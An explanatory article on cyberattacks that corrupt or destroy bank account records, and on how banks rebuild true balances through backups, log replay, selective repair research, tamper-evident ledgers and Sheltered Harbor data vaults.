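# Attacks on Bank Records and How Banks Rebuild the True Accounts

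## How a bank keeps its accounts, and how an attack makes them false

An attack on bank records is a cyberattack that deletes, encrypts or alters a bank's records of its customers' accounts. It is called an integrity attack because it makes records false or unusable, rather than stealing or leaking them. Such attacks are especially serious for banks because a deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and the entry in the bank's records is, for practical purposes, the money.

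To recover from an attack, a bank has to get its machines running again and then work out what each customer really held, using old copies of its accounts, transaction logs and the records of other institutions. This section starts with bookkeeping because the repair methods rely on it.

### Entries, ledgers and balances

Banks use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as equal debits and credits. A credit to a customer's account raises what the bank owes that customer, and a debit lowers it. For things the bank owns, such as cash, a debit raises the balance and a credit lowers it. Total debits must always equal total credits, so a one-sided entry makes the two totals differ.

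Take a toy bank with three customers. Ana holds 500, Ben 300 and Cy 200, so the bank owes 1,000. Against these deposits it has 900 in its account at the central bank, which is where banks keep the money they use to pay one another, and 100 in its cash machines. (A real bank would have lent most of the money out and would have capital of its own. The arithmetic works the same way.)

Suppose that one day Ana pays Ben 50, Cy takes 20 out of a cash machine, and Ben's employer, which uses a different bank, pays Ben 100.

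| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total deposits | At central bank | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Ana pays Ben | −50 | +50 | | | | |
| Cy withdraws cash | | | −20 | −20 | | −20 |
| Employer pays Ben | | +100 | | +100 | +100 | |
| Closing | 450 | 450 | 180 | 1,080 | 1,000 | 80 |

The ledger is the record of every entry on every account. The first three columns are the customer ledger, which has a line for each customer's dealings. The last three are the general ledger, which has the totals for the whole bank. The customer accounts must add up to the deposits line in the general ledger, and deposits must equal the assets the bank holds against them. At the close, deposits and assets are both 1,080.

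A balance is therefore a derived figure:

closing balance = opening balance + credits − debits

Ben's balance of 450 is 300 + 50 + 100. Anyone with a trustworthy opening figure and a complete list of the entries since can recompute it. Core systems usually store the running balance too, but only because adding up years of entries for every card purchase would be slow.

An old name for the list of entries is the journal. India's law on bankers' books, in the text on Indian Kanoon, gives a banker's ordinary books as a cash-book, a day-book or journal, and a ledger. A journal lists transactions in the order they happened, and a ledger sorts them by account. In a modern database, the transaction log serves as the journal.

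### The core banking system and the end of the day

A bank's core banking system is the software and database that hold its accounts and post entries to them. *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) lists the functions of every core system as managing accounts and customer profiles, posting deposits and withdrawals, processing loans and maintaining the general ledger. Many US banks and credit unions run cores up to 40 years old, on mainframes, with components that years of patches have tangled together. The largest banks tend to run their own cores, while most smaller ones outsource to a specialist firm. *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) reports that three such firms dominate the US market. An intruder inside one of them could in principle reach the ledgers of many banks.

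A bank does not treat its balances as settled until it closes the day. *Processing of Deposit Accounts* (2009), a rule from the FDIC, the US agency that insures deposits and takes over failed banks, describes the procedure. Each bank sets cutoff times, which differ for cheques, wire transfers, cash machines and tellers. Transactions before the cutoff count towards that day, and later ones generally count towards the next business day. Some banks post entries as they arrive, but when the FDIC wrote the rule, most still held at least some of them for a batch run in the evening or early morning. Either way, each account ends the day with one ledger balance, which the FDIC uses if the bank fails.

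The close helps recovery because the books ought to balance at that point, which makes it a natural time to copy them. Instant payments are eroding this pause. According to the Kansas City Fed, they run round the clock and have to reach the customer's account within seconds, while a bank can post batch and wire payments a few hours late if it must. Those hours give a bank some slack when its ledger is in doubt.

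### Who else has records, and whose record counts

The toy bank is not the only one writing things down. Other parties keep records of some of the same dealings:

- the central bank, which keeps the account with the 900 in it and records each movement on it (where banks save up their payments and settle only the difference, the movement may be a single net figure);
- correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks, often for payments abroad;
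- card networks, which log purchases and many cash withdrawals;
- clearing houses, which collect payments between banks and work out what each bank owes;
- securities depositories, which keep balances and ownership records for shares and bonds;
- customers, with their statements, receipts and, if they are companies, full books of their own.

Outside records cover only some of the toy bank's transactions. The 100 from Ben's employer left records at the employer's bank and the central bank. Ana's 50 to Ben left none outside the toy bank except in her own papers and Ben's, because it was an internal transfer, a payment between two customers of the same bank. Bits on Blocks (2017), a blog that explains payment systems, notes that the bank clears such payments itself. If Cy withdrew cash from a machine belonging to Cy's bank, there may be no entry at any outside institution, but staff can count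 the notes left in the machine.

The authoritative record among these is the one that settles a dispute about what an account holds. For money, that is generally the ledger of the institution that owes the money.

For deposits, the authoritative record is the bank's own ledger. US law is most explicit about this where deposit insurance is at stake. Under the regulation in the eCFR's *Deposit Insurance Coverage*, the FDIC presumes that depositors own funds in the way the failed bank's "deposit account records" indicate. If it judges those records clear and unambiguous, they bind the depositor, and it considers no others when deciding who owns the funds. Deposit account records include account ledgers but expressly exclude account statements, deposit slips and cancelled cheques. The FDIC may look beyond the records if it believes that they misrepresent who owns the money and that this would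 increase the insurance payout. The 2009 rule also lets it correct errors in the balances after the day of failure.

That regulation governs insurance claims, not ordinary disputes between a bank and its customer. British law is less strict. Under section 3 of the *Bankers' Books Evidence Act 1879*, still in force, a copy of an entry in a banker's book is prima facie evidence, in all legal proceedings, of the entry and of the transactions and accounts it records. This means that a court accepts the copy until someone shows otherwise. If the ledger gives Ana 400 and her last statement gives 500, the court starts from 400, but she can use the statement as evidence against that figure.

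The central bank's ledger is the authoritative record of central-bank money, and the toy bank's own entry of 900 is only a copy. A payment between two banks is complete once the central bank has moved the amount from one account to the other. Likewise, a correspondent bank's ledger is the authoritative record of the account it holds for another bank.

A bank that keeps securities for its customers may hold the authoritative record or a copy, depending on the country. In the UK, the depository's electronic register is the legal register for shares that exist without paper certificates. In the US, investors who hold shares through a broker mostly have a right that arises from an entry in the broker's own books, with the depository one level further up.

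The awkward consequence is for deposits: the record that counts for Ana's 500 is the same record that an attacker would change.

### Destroyed records and false ones

A destructive attack deletes or encrypts records, and the victim notices at once or soon after because the systems stop. Silent corruption leaves false records in place, and systems keep using them as if they were correct. Guidance from US bank examiners, as summarised by the National Law Review, makes roughly the same distinction between data destruction, where data is erased or unusable, and data corruption, where someone alters it without authorisation.

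Terms vary between documents. The Industry Working Group, which included securities depositories, a clearing house and two central banks, published *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* in 2021. (FMIs are financial market infrastructures, the shared systems that clear, settle and record transactions.) The paper classes ransomware as a problem of "data availability" and keeps "data integrity" for cases in which the results of processing can no longer be trusted. Its example of an integrity problem is an extra digit on every cash or securities transfer. That would be a disaster, but it would probably be noticed soon, since the other party to each transfer would object to the amount.

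A bank's checks miss a false change that agrees with all the other records. If someone falsely adds 100 to Cy's account in the toy bank's opening figures and changes nothing else, the customer accounts add up to 1,100 while the general ledger still shows 1,000, and the check at the close finds the difference that night. If a second false entry raises the recorded balance at the central bank to 1,000, the toy bank's books agree with each other, but the central bank's own figure is 900, so comparing the two sets of records (reconciliation) exposes the change. If the second entry instead takes the 100 from Ana, the customer accounts still total 1,000 and the books still match the central bank's figure and the cash, so neither double entry nor reconciliation reveals the change. Ana is the person most likely to notice it, when she next looks at her account.

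Destructive attacks are much easier to notice and to date. In one stylised scenario in the *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) from CPMI-IOSCO, the international committees of central banks and securities regulators, ransomware encrypts a payment or settlement system together with its nearline backups. Only offline copies remain, and an outage of several days is inevitable. But the operator knows on the first morning that it has been attacked, and it has a rough idea of which copies to try first.

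### Why a live replica does not help

Banks have long used replication to protect themselves against fires, floods and disk failures. They keep a second copy of the database at another site and update it continuously. The core system sends each entry it records to the second site, which applies it to its own copy. In the strictest arrangement, the first site confirms a payment only after the second has acknowledged the entry. In looser arrangements, the second copy runs slightly behind, often by seconds. If the first site burns down, the second takes over with almost nothing missing.

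The copying process does not check whether an entry is true. A false credit to Cy reaches the second site in the same form as a real one, and the site applies it. Deletions are copied in the same way, so adding replicas only puts the same wrong figure in more places.

US regulators have warned for years that replication can spread corrupted data to a bank's backups. An early statement on destructive malware from the FFIEC, the council of federal bank examiners, noted that corrupted data may replicate to backup systems and that attackers may also target the mirrored site. The *Joint Statement on Heightened Cybersecurity Risk* (2020), from the FDIC and the OCC, which supervises national banks, said that replication speeds recovery but can also quickly carry corruption into the backup data, "potentially making the damage irreversible". The Industry Working Group, representing the operators'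 side, reached the same view. Switching to another data centre works when the damage is confined to one site, but in the group's extreme scenarios every data centre is affected, and the group assumes that all the online copies inside the organisation are bad. It counted even "data bunkers", built for safekeeping, among the places that ordinary replication could corrupt. These warnings are based on how the systems are designed rather than on a count of incidents, but the reasoning is hard to dispute.

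A backup copy helps against a false entry if it was made before the entry and the attacker cannot reach it. The FDIC and OCC suggest keeping backups on a separate part of the network or offline, for example on tape. A data vault is a stricter version. It holds a copy of key account data apart from the bank's network, in a form that cannot be changed.

### Four measures of time

Two of the standard measures for recovery come from planning for ordinary outages, and CPMI-IOSCO reproduces their definitions from the standards bodies NIST and ISO. The recovery point is the moment before the disruption to which a bank can restore its data, so it sets how much recent data may be lost. ISO notes that it is also called "maximum data loss". The recovery time is how long restoration may take before the harm becomes unacceptable. NIST adds an allowance, called work recovery time, for checking systems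 and data once they are running again. This checking may be a formality after a disk failure, but it can be most of the work after an integrity attack. The Industry Working Group describes a direct trade-off between the speed and accuracy of recovery.

Describing silent corruption requires two more terms. The detection delay is the time between the first false entry and its discovery. The retention period is the age of the oldest copy the bank still keeps.

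Suppose the toy bank copies its ledger at every close and keeps each copy for 30 days. If ransomware strikes at eleven at night, the bank loses at most that day's entries. Now suppose someone plants a false entry at noon on 1 March. If the bank finds it on 11 March, the detection delay is ten days. The bank can restore the clean copy from the close of 28 February and re-enter the ten days of genuine entries made since. If it finds the false entry on 15 April, the oldest surviving copy dates from 16 March. All thirty copies are now contaminated backups, meaning backups that contain false entries or the attacker's software, and the bank has to look elsewhere for the true accounts.

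The nightly schedule was meant to give a recovery point of one day. In the March case the actual recovery point was ten days, and in the April case the bank had no clean copy to restore. If the bank had kept its copies for 60 days, it would still have had the 28 February copy on 15 April, provided the attacker could not reach it. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, wants banks' continuity planning to include the ability to protect offline backups from destructive malware.

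## Methods for repairing a ledger that contains false entries

If the toy bank restores its 28 February copy on 11 March, it still has to re-enter ten days of wages, rent and card purchases while leaving out the false entries. Database researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, some using bank accounts as their example.

### The log and the chosen moment

Most databases keep a write-ahead log. Before the database changes a stored balance, it writes a description of the change to the log, and it treats a transaction as committed, meaning final, once that description is on disk. If the power fails halfway through a transfer, the database reads the log when it restarts, finishes the transactions that had committed and cancels the rest, so Ana cannot lose 50 without Ben gaining it.

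The same log lets an operator restore the database to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the false entry. The operator loads an old copy, and the database reapplies the logged transactions in order up to that moment. The bank must have arranged in advance to keep both the copy and an unbroken log from the time of the copy onwards.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much depends on that preparation. Most of their study concerns AI agents, but in one part a script applied a fixed list of 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table or overwriting every row, to four widely used databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without preparation, none of the four offered a way to undo a committed mistake. Of the mistakes that applied to each database, 17 of 21 permanently destroyed protected rows on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on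 MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the backups that each vendor documents, the number fell to zero on all four.

The test was easy because the script made each mistake straight after the backup, with no honest transactions in between. It shows that the documented procedure works, but not how many honest transactions a bank would lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created remained after the restoration, because the backup covered the application's own tables but not the database's list of users. A bank that restored its ledger this way without checking that list might leave the intruder with access to the repaired accounts.

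### Why a full rollback erases honest transactions

Crash recovery treats a false transfer like any other committed transaction. Liu, Jing and colleagues point out in *The Design and Implementation of a Self-Healing Database System* that ordinary recovery mechanisms do not distinguish legitimate from malicious activity. An operator using them can only choose a time to restore the database to, and loses every transaction committed after it, including the legitimate ones.

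Put the toy bank back to its opening position, with Ana on 500, Ben on 300 and Cy on 200, and suppose that the following happens in one afternoon:

1. At noon, a false entry moves 100 from Ana to Ben.
2. At one o'clock, Ben pays 350 to a customer of another bank.
3. At two o'clock, Cy pays Ana 50.

The ledger now shows Ana with 450, Ben with 50 and Cy with 150, a total of 650. The bank has 550 at the central bank and 100 in cash, also 650. The books balance at the close, so again only Ana is likely to notice.

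If the bank then restores the ledger to 11:59, the balances return to 500, 300 and 200. This gives Ana her 100 back but erases Cy's payment to her. It also shows Ben holding 300 again, although he has already paid out 350. Deposits total 1,000, but assets total only 650. The missing 350 is at the other bank and will stay there because of settlement finality, the legal rule that nobody can undo a completed payment between institutions.

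### Tracing what the false entry touched

Selective repair tries to remove the false entry and keep the honest ones. Much of the later work builds on a method by Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu, published in 2002 as *Recovery from Malicious Transactions*. Luenam and Liu, in *ODAM*, turned it into a repair tool for Oracle databases and give a short account of the algorithm. It starts from a list of transactions already known to be false and a log of everything that each transaction read and wrote. A program then works through the log from the oldest entry to the newest:

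- When it comes to a false transaction, it marks every record that the transaction wrote as dirty.
- When it comes to an honest transaction that read a dirty record, it marks everything that this transaction wrote as dirty too.
- It undoes both sorts of transaction by putting each damaged record back to its last value before the damage, and then removes the mark.

An honest transaction that read only clean records stays where it is.

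On the toy bank, the algorithm has to undo everything that happened that afternoon, only two hours after one false entry. The false transfer wrote Ana's and Ben's balances. Ben's payment read Ben's balance to check that he had the money, so it goes on the list. Cy's payment read Ana's balance to add 50 to it, so it goes on the list too. Cy's own balance then becomes dirty, even though 150 is correct. In a bank with a million customers, most people would have had no dealings with Ana or Ben in those two hours, and their accounts would stay untouched.

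The bank then has to redo the honest transactions in their original order.

| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger as found | 450 | 50 | 150 | 650 |
| After undoing all three entries | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Redo Ben's payment of 350 | 500 | −50 | 200 | 650 |
| Redo Cy's payment of 50 to Ana | 550 | −50 | 150 | 650 |

The repaired ledger and the false one both total 650, which matches the bank's assets, so we can't use the total to choose between them. The last row is right because each entry used to calculate it is genuine.

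Ben is now overdrawn by 50. In accounting terms, the bank owes Ana and Cy 700 and has a new asset, a loan of 50 to Ben. If Ben had nothing to do with the false entry, he spent money that his bank's ledger showed as his. Whether he repays the 50 or the bank absorbs the loss is a legal and commercial question.

*Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) distinguishes rollback from compensation, which undoes a committed transaction without returning the database to an earlier state. In a ledger, compensation is a correcting entry. Moving 100 from Ben back to Ana today changes Ana's balance from 450 to 550 and Ben's from 50 to −50. This shorter method reaches the same result in one step and keeps both the false entry and its correction visible to an auditor.

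The shortcut works because a balance is a sum, and the order of adding does not matter. It fails where the bank has calculated something from the false balance. Suppose Ana had also tried to pay 420 in rent at half past twelve, when the ledger showed her with 400, and the bank had refused the payment and charged her a fee of 10. The correcting entry returns her 100 but not the fee. Tracing would find the fee, because the transaction that charged it read a dirty balance. Interest, overdraft charges and credit limits cause the same problem. Ko, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Ultraverse*, observe that most services still write compensating transactions by hand, and that it becomes hard to be sure these are correct as a system grows.

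### What prototypes cost and how fast they repaired

Tracing adds work even when there is no attack, because it needs a record of what each transaction read. Standard database logs omit reads because crash recovery doesn't need them. Luenam and Liu worked out the reads by matching each transaction against a stored list of patterns. In ITDB, the "self-healing" database of Liu and colleagues, a program between the application and an Oracle database relayed every transaction. In tests of the September 2002 prototype, response times rose by 11 to 20% for small transactions and by 37 to 68% for large ones. The tests sent each read and write as a separate statement, so they probably overstated the slowdown.

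ITDB repaired a database while users continued to use it, so a new transaction could read a damaged balance before the repair program reached it. Luenam and Liu warn that if damage spreads faster than the program repairs it, the repair may never end. ITDB could lock suspect records or slow down new transactions to stay ahead, but this would shut some customers out of sound accounts. The 2018 architecture instead divides the data into partitions to keep damage from spreading. Bank accounts seem poorly suited to this approach, since customers pay one another all day and the payments would cross the partitions.

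Liu and colleagues simulated the detector because they had no data on real intrusions. They timed repairs only from its alarm, so the delay before the alarm had no effect on their repair times. Yet they called the spread of damage during that delay the most challenging problem in the field. A database of the period could run over 1,000 transactions a second, while detection took seconds or minutes.

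The alternative to tracing is to restore a clean copy and replay every honest transaction since. As Rhujittawiwat, Ravan and colleagues note, the database is then unavailable until the replay ends. Ko and colleagues measured how long that might be. Their system, Ultraverse, works out from the text of each database command which columns and rows it touches, and replays only the commands that depend on the false one. In their worked example, a false transfer of $100 goes from Alice to Bob. Charlie opens an account later, and since he has had no dealings with either of them, Ultraverse skips him. They compared the two approaches on a history of a billion transactions:

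| Workload | Hours to replay everything | Hours to replay dependent transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Order processing | 84.6 | 8.5 |
| Telephone subscribers | 95.8 | 0.4 |
| Product reviews | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Airline seats | 135.6 | 1.1 |
| Synthetic stress test | 101.0 | 5.1 |
| Invoicing | 120.2 | 0.3 |

Ultraverse's extra record-keeping slowed normal database operation by 0.6 to 9.5%. It did its replay in a temporary copy, so the live database needed only a brief lock at the end.

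None of these workloads is a bank ledger, and I expect a bank ledger to do worse than most of them. Ultraverse groups transactions that share a customer, and merges any two groups that have a customer in common. If Ana pays Ben and Ben pays Cy, both payments end up in the same group. Over several weeks, payments between customers could put a large part of a bank's transactions in one group.

*Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repairs web applications without tracing dependencies. It restores a clean snapshot, filters out the malicious operations and replays the rest. Filtering is the hard part because a busy database mixes operations from many users. In one trial, Ancora picked out exactly the two database writes made by an attack among 5,398. An older machine-learning tool flagged 15 writes, 13 of them legitimate, and undoing those would have damaged 13 sound records.

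Ancora took an average of 9.03 seconds to recover 1,000 database operations, though the time ranged from about 1 to 46 seconds depending on the application. It slowed responses by up to 19.8%. It also stored about 580 kibibytes of logs and backups per request, or nearly six terabytes a day at ten million daily requests.

### Entries that replay gets wrong

Replaying a legitimate command can produce the wrong balance. Many applications read a balance, do the subtraction themselves and send the database the result. When Ben paid out 350 at one o'clock, the software read 400 and may have sent the command "set Ben's balance to 50" rather than "subtract 350". If the bank removes the false transfer and replays that command literally, Ben's balance is 50 again. With Ana at 550 and Cy at 150, the ledger totals 750 against assets of 650, so it still includes the false 100.

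The close would at least expose that error. Ko and colleagues avoid it by moving the application's calculations into the database, so that replay recalculates the new balance. This requires rewriting the application, which would be a large job for a bank whose core system is decades old. Ancora re-executes the recorded text of each command, so it seems vulnerable to the error wherever an application writes balances it has already calculated. Its 99.9% accuracy score measures whether it restored the right set of operations and does not test for this error.

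Payments that the corrected balance no longer covers are harder to repair. Ko and colleagues describe a customer who starts with $200 and sends $100 to someone else. If the repair lowers the starting balance to $50, the replayed payment fails for lack of funds. The researchers let engineers substitute a different amount, reasoning that the customer might have sent less. The toy bank can neither drop nor change Ben's payment of 350, because the central bank has already moved the money. It has to force the entry through and record the overdraft. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Ancora, which can list malicious requests sent to an outside service such as a payment gateway but cannot reverse their effects there.

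All these tools also need to be given a list of false transactions. Ancora relies on a detection system or a human analyst for the list, and Ultraverse needs the bank to have already identified the bad command. If an attacker made five false entries and the bank knows of four, the repaired ledger still contains the fifth. Flagging more transactions would catch more false entries, but it would also catch more honest payments. Liu and colleagues cited work from around 2000 that caught about 80% of fraudulent card transactions with a false alarm rate just under 17%, and no bank could automatically undo honest payments at anything like that rate.

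### How long the copies have to last

Every method that begins from a clean copy requires the bank to detect the false entry within the retention period, while it still has such a copy, as the toy bank's March and April cases showed. The bank must then replay every day since the last copy it made before the false entry. If it copies its ledger daily, that copy is at most a day older than the entry.

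Suppose the toy bank still keeps its daily copies for 30 days, but also copies its ledger at the end of each month and keeps those copies for a year.

| Discovery after | Daily copies for 30 days | Daily copies, plus monthly copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Clean copy, 10 to 11 days to replay | The same |
| 45 days | No clean copy | Clean copy, 45 to 76 days to replay |

At the unlucky end of that range, someone plants a false entry on 30 March and the bank finds it 45 days later, on 14 May. The monthly copies from the end of March and the end of April both contain it, so the bank has to go back to the 28 February copy and replay 75 days of transactions. Even so, monthly copies are worthwhile because they raise the total only from 30 to 42 and leave the bank with a clean copy if it takes about eleven months to find the false entry. Extending the daily copies to 60 days would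 take 60 copies and cover less than two months.

The bank in this example also needs at least 75 days of unbroken log, because with only 30 days it could restore the February balances from the February copy and nothing more.

In five of the six workloads Ko and colleagues timed, full replay ran at roughly 7 to 12 million transactions an hour. At that rate, a bank that posts ten million entries a day would need about an hour to replay each day of delay, so 75 days would take around three days, during which more entries would arrive. Selective replay should be quicker, but a long delay gives the damage more time to spread, which increases the share of entries to replay.

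### Hash chains, Merkle trees and ledger tables

Replaying 75 days of log is useful only if nobody has altered the log. Tamper-evident logs address this risk with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

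In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes entry 5 of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute them all in a fraction of a second. The hash chain is therefore useful only if the bank has saved the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, so that it can compare the saved hash with the one in the log.

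Checking a chain is slow because the checker must recompute every link between the entry in question and the saved hash. A Merkle tree makes checking faster by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash covers every entry. With four entries, someone who holds the root can check entry 3 using only that entry, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. They recompute the root from these and see whether it matches. For a million entries, the check takes about 20 hashes.

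Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind for a log that keeps growing. They assume that the computer keeping the log may be untrustworthy, so auditors challenge it to prove that an entry they know about is still there and that the current log agrees with the log they saw before. In Crosby and Wallach's benchmarks, the design handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. It protects entries made before an intruder takes control of the computer. After that, the intruder can add false entries, and the tree will preserve them in the same way as true ones.

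Commercial databases now offer the same idea as a built-in feature. *SQL Ledger* (Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) described Microsoft's version, and *Ledger now generally available in Azure SQL Database* (Vanhove, 2022) announced its release on the company's cloud service. SQL Server 2022 and later versions also include it. According to documentation quoted by the blog Born SQL, the database hashes its recent transactions together through a Merkle tree every 30 seconds. Microsoft presents the feature as protection even against database administrators, who can normally change anything.

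The bank still has to run the check. Vanhove (2026), in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, complains that many customers create ledger tables but skip the verification procedure that would reveal tampering. An altered record can go unnoticed for as long as the interval between checks, so checking every night would limit the detection delay for this kind of change to a day. It would also narrow the search for a clean copy, because the change must have happened between the last check that passed and the first that failed.

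If an intruder had made the false noon transfer by editing Ana's stored balance directly, bypassing the database's normal processing, the next verification would fail. If the transfer went in as an ordinary entry, the database hashed it along with all the others, and verification passes every night. The hash shows that nobody has changed the entry since noon, but not that Ana agreed to the transfer.

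## What vault standards and regulations require

A bank that wants to restore an old ledger and replay its log needs a copy the attacker could not reach. Over the past decade, US banks have agreed on a common design for a copy that should survive an attack, and regulators in Europe and Asia have written rules with a similar aim. These documents describe what a bank is supposed to build, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work, particularly where the publisher sells the equipment.

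### Sheltered Harbor

Sheltered Harbor is the US industry's standard for data vaults, and the non-profit organisation that wrote it has the same name. The standard grew out of the Hamilton Series, exercises in which the US Treasury and financial firms rehearse for cyberattacks. Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025), a slide presentation that Norway's central bank posted online, traces the idea to an exercise based on the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, when critical systems and their backups failed together. The participants concluded that a similar attack on even one financial institution could damage public confidence.

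In April 2020, Sheltered Harbor's president, Carlos Recalde, asked in *The Best Defense is a Plan C* how the FDIC would know who had an account, or how much was in it, if it took over a failing bank whose data was corrupt or gone. He explained that bank branches used to receive printed balance reports every night, and customers had passbooks that the bank stamped with their latest transactions, but now there is usually no paper trail. Corrupt or missing data is a serious problem for the FDIC, which presumes that a failed bank's own records are right.

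Lawrence (2021) counts 34 founding organisations of Sheltered Harbor in *Sheltered Harbor*, a research brief for the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. They included banks, brokerages, credit unions, clearing houses, trade associations and suppliers of core systems. Recalde advised them against building one central store for everybody's data, which would have been expensive and would itself have become a target. Instead, each bank keeps its own vault or uses a service provider's, and all the vaults follow a shared specification, which Sheltered Harbor first issued in September 2016.

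According to Davis Polk, the law firm that advised on its formation, the organisation is a limited liability company that operates under FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information about cyber threats. Membership is voluntary and in 2021 cost between $250 and $50,000 a year, depending on the size of the institution.

Sheltered Harbor grew quickly and then levelled off. ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC Announces New Cyber Resilience Initiative* (2016) reported that the institutions involved at launch held almost 60% of US retail bank and brokerage accounts. By 2021, according to Lawrence, over 130 institutions were taking part, with nearly three-quarters of US deposits and brokerage accounts. The June 2025 deck lists more than 150 participants, which hold about 72% of deposit accounts, 70% of retail brokerage assets, and 41% of assets under management and in retirement and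 similar plans.

These percentages overstate how many accounts are in a vault, because they cover every account at an institution that has joined. After joining, a participant still has to build the vault, write a resilience plan, choose somewhere to restore the data, test the recovery and pass an independent audit. The deck doesn't include the number of certified institutions, although ICBA's *Sheltered Harbor*, a page from the trade association for US community banks, describes a registry of them. The deck also lists separate certificates for the vault and for the resilience plan. A bank with only the vault certificate has shown that it can store its accounts safely, but not that its customers could get at their money.

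Sheltered Harbor then decided to close. FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*, online by May 2026, reports that the board approved the closure and that the key assets will pass to FS-ISAC. A group of senior resilience executives from FS-ISAC's member firms will manage the specification, and all members will be able to read it. Previously only participants and auditors could read it, so more banks may end up using the design.

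But the notice does not cover certification, the yearly audits or the vaults already in use. The banks control their own vaults and can presumably keep filling them. If the audits stop, though, nobody independent will check that a vault is really separate from the network, which is hard for a bank to judge in its own systems.

### One night in the vault

The public descriptions give the outline of the nightly routine. The finer technical detail comes from vendors, mainly Cohesity's *Glossary terms for NetBackup Sheltered Harbor solution* and an implementation guide from Veritas, which used to sell the same backup product. For the toy bank, a night would go roughly like this:

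1. After the close, the bank extracts its key account data from the core system. That means Ana with 450, Ben with 450 and Cy with 180, and enough about each of them for another firm to know whose money it is.
2. Software converts the extract into the standard format, which holds data only and no executable code.
3. The software validates the files and calculates a hash of them, so that the bank can later tell whether anyone has changed them.
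4. It compresses the account files and the hashes into an archive and encrypts it. A separate set of cryptographic parameters is needed to open the archive, so this has to survive the attack as well.
5. The archive goes to the vault, which stores it in a form that nobody can alter or delete.
6. The vaulting software sends a message to Sheltered Harbor's monitoring log as proof that the archive has arrived.

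A Sheltered Harbor vault differs most from an ordinary backup in the second step. A full backup includes programs and system settings, and the attacker's software may be among them. Lawrence notes that such code can go unnoticed for months or years, so a bank has to assume that even its unalterable backups may be infected and scan them before use. A plain list of accounts and balances leaves far less room for malicious code, but the bank can't use the list without a system that can read it.

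*A Sheltered Harbor in a Cyber Storm*, a 2021 white paper by Sheltered Harbor and Dell Technologies, sets out five requirements for the vault. The vault must be immutable, isolated from both the production and backup systems, and able to survive and remain accessible when the bank's infrastructure fails. It must not depend on any single production environment, and the bank must own the data and control the vault. The paper is partly sales material, since Dell sells vault equipment, but the requirements are Sheltered Harbor's own.

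Immutable storage prevents anyone from altering or deleting data before a set date. According to Lawrence, it must stop even an administrator who has the key. This matters because an intruder who steals an administrator's password gets all of that person's powers. Dell's version uses a retention lock that the company built to meet a rule on keeping business records and later strengthened against attackers.

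Isolating the vault is harder because new data has to enter it every night. A tape in a safe has no network connection, but someone has to carry it there and reading it back is slow, so Lawrence expects most banks to choose disks. Dell's design keeps the vault's connection off most of the time and lets only the vault's side switch it on, so an intruder who controls the bank's main systems cannot open it from there. In the Veritas arrangement, the vault's server needs an outbound connection to the production server to report that it has imported the copy. "Air-gapped" in vendors' documents can therefore mean that the link opens only briefly and from one side. Such a vault is still far more isolated than a live replica.

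Small banks may have little control over their vaults, since the company that runs their core system may run the vault as well. According to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor* page, such a bank still had to join Sheltered Harbor itself and write its own resilience plan. The bank is therefore responsible for a vault it did not design.

### Getting customers their money

After a destructive attack, the toy bank might have a perfect copy of its accounts but no computer to run them on. Lawrence reports that the founders decided a complete spare set of systems would be too expensive for any one institution. Instead, each participant names a restoration platform in advance. This is a system at a service provider or another bank that can read the standard files and give customers access to their accounts. Because every participant uses the same format, one platform can serve many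 banks using only their data.

The aim is to make the accounts available within a day, as they stood at the previous day's close. The platform lets customers do only two things, see their balances and get cash. According to the white paper, Sheltered Harbor chose these two to protect public confidence, and because the arrangement only has to last until the bank recovers or the authorities step in to deal with its failure.

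Everything else, including new loans, most business services and payments that depend on up-to-the-minute balances, must wait until the bank's own systems are back. Lawrence points out that data from the previous day's close is recent enough to prevent a crisis but too old for many banking operations. Some smaller banks have private agreements to back each other up, which can cover more services.

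Recalde promises customers access to "at least some of their funds", and the toy bank shows why it might not be all of them. Suppose Ana pays 400 in rent to a customer of another bank the morning after the close, and at three o'clock an attacker encrypts everything. The vault shows her balance as 450, but she really has 50. If the platform lets her withdraw all 450, she ends up 400 overdrawn. With a limit of 100 per customer, she ends up only 50 overdrawn and can still buy food. The bank then has to find out about the rent and every other payment since the close, because none of them are in the vault.

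The American Bankers Association describes the trigger for the resilience plan as the failure of all other options for restoring critical systems, including the backups. According to the June 2025 deck, the bank first invokes its ordinary continuity plan. If that plan looks likely to miss its recovery time, the bank issues a warning and starts the resilience plan, and someone then has to authorise access to funds on the platform. Work on the bank's own systems continues throughout. If the one-day target runs from the start of the outage, a bank that spends eighteen hours on its ordinary plan has six hours left for the remaining steps.

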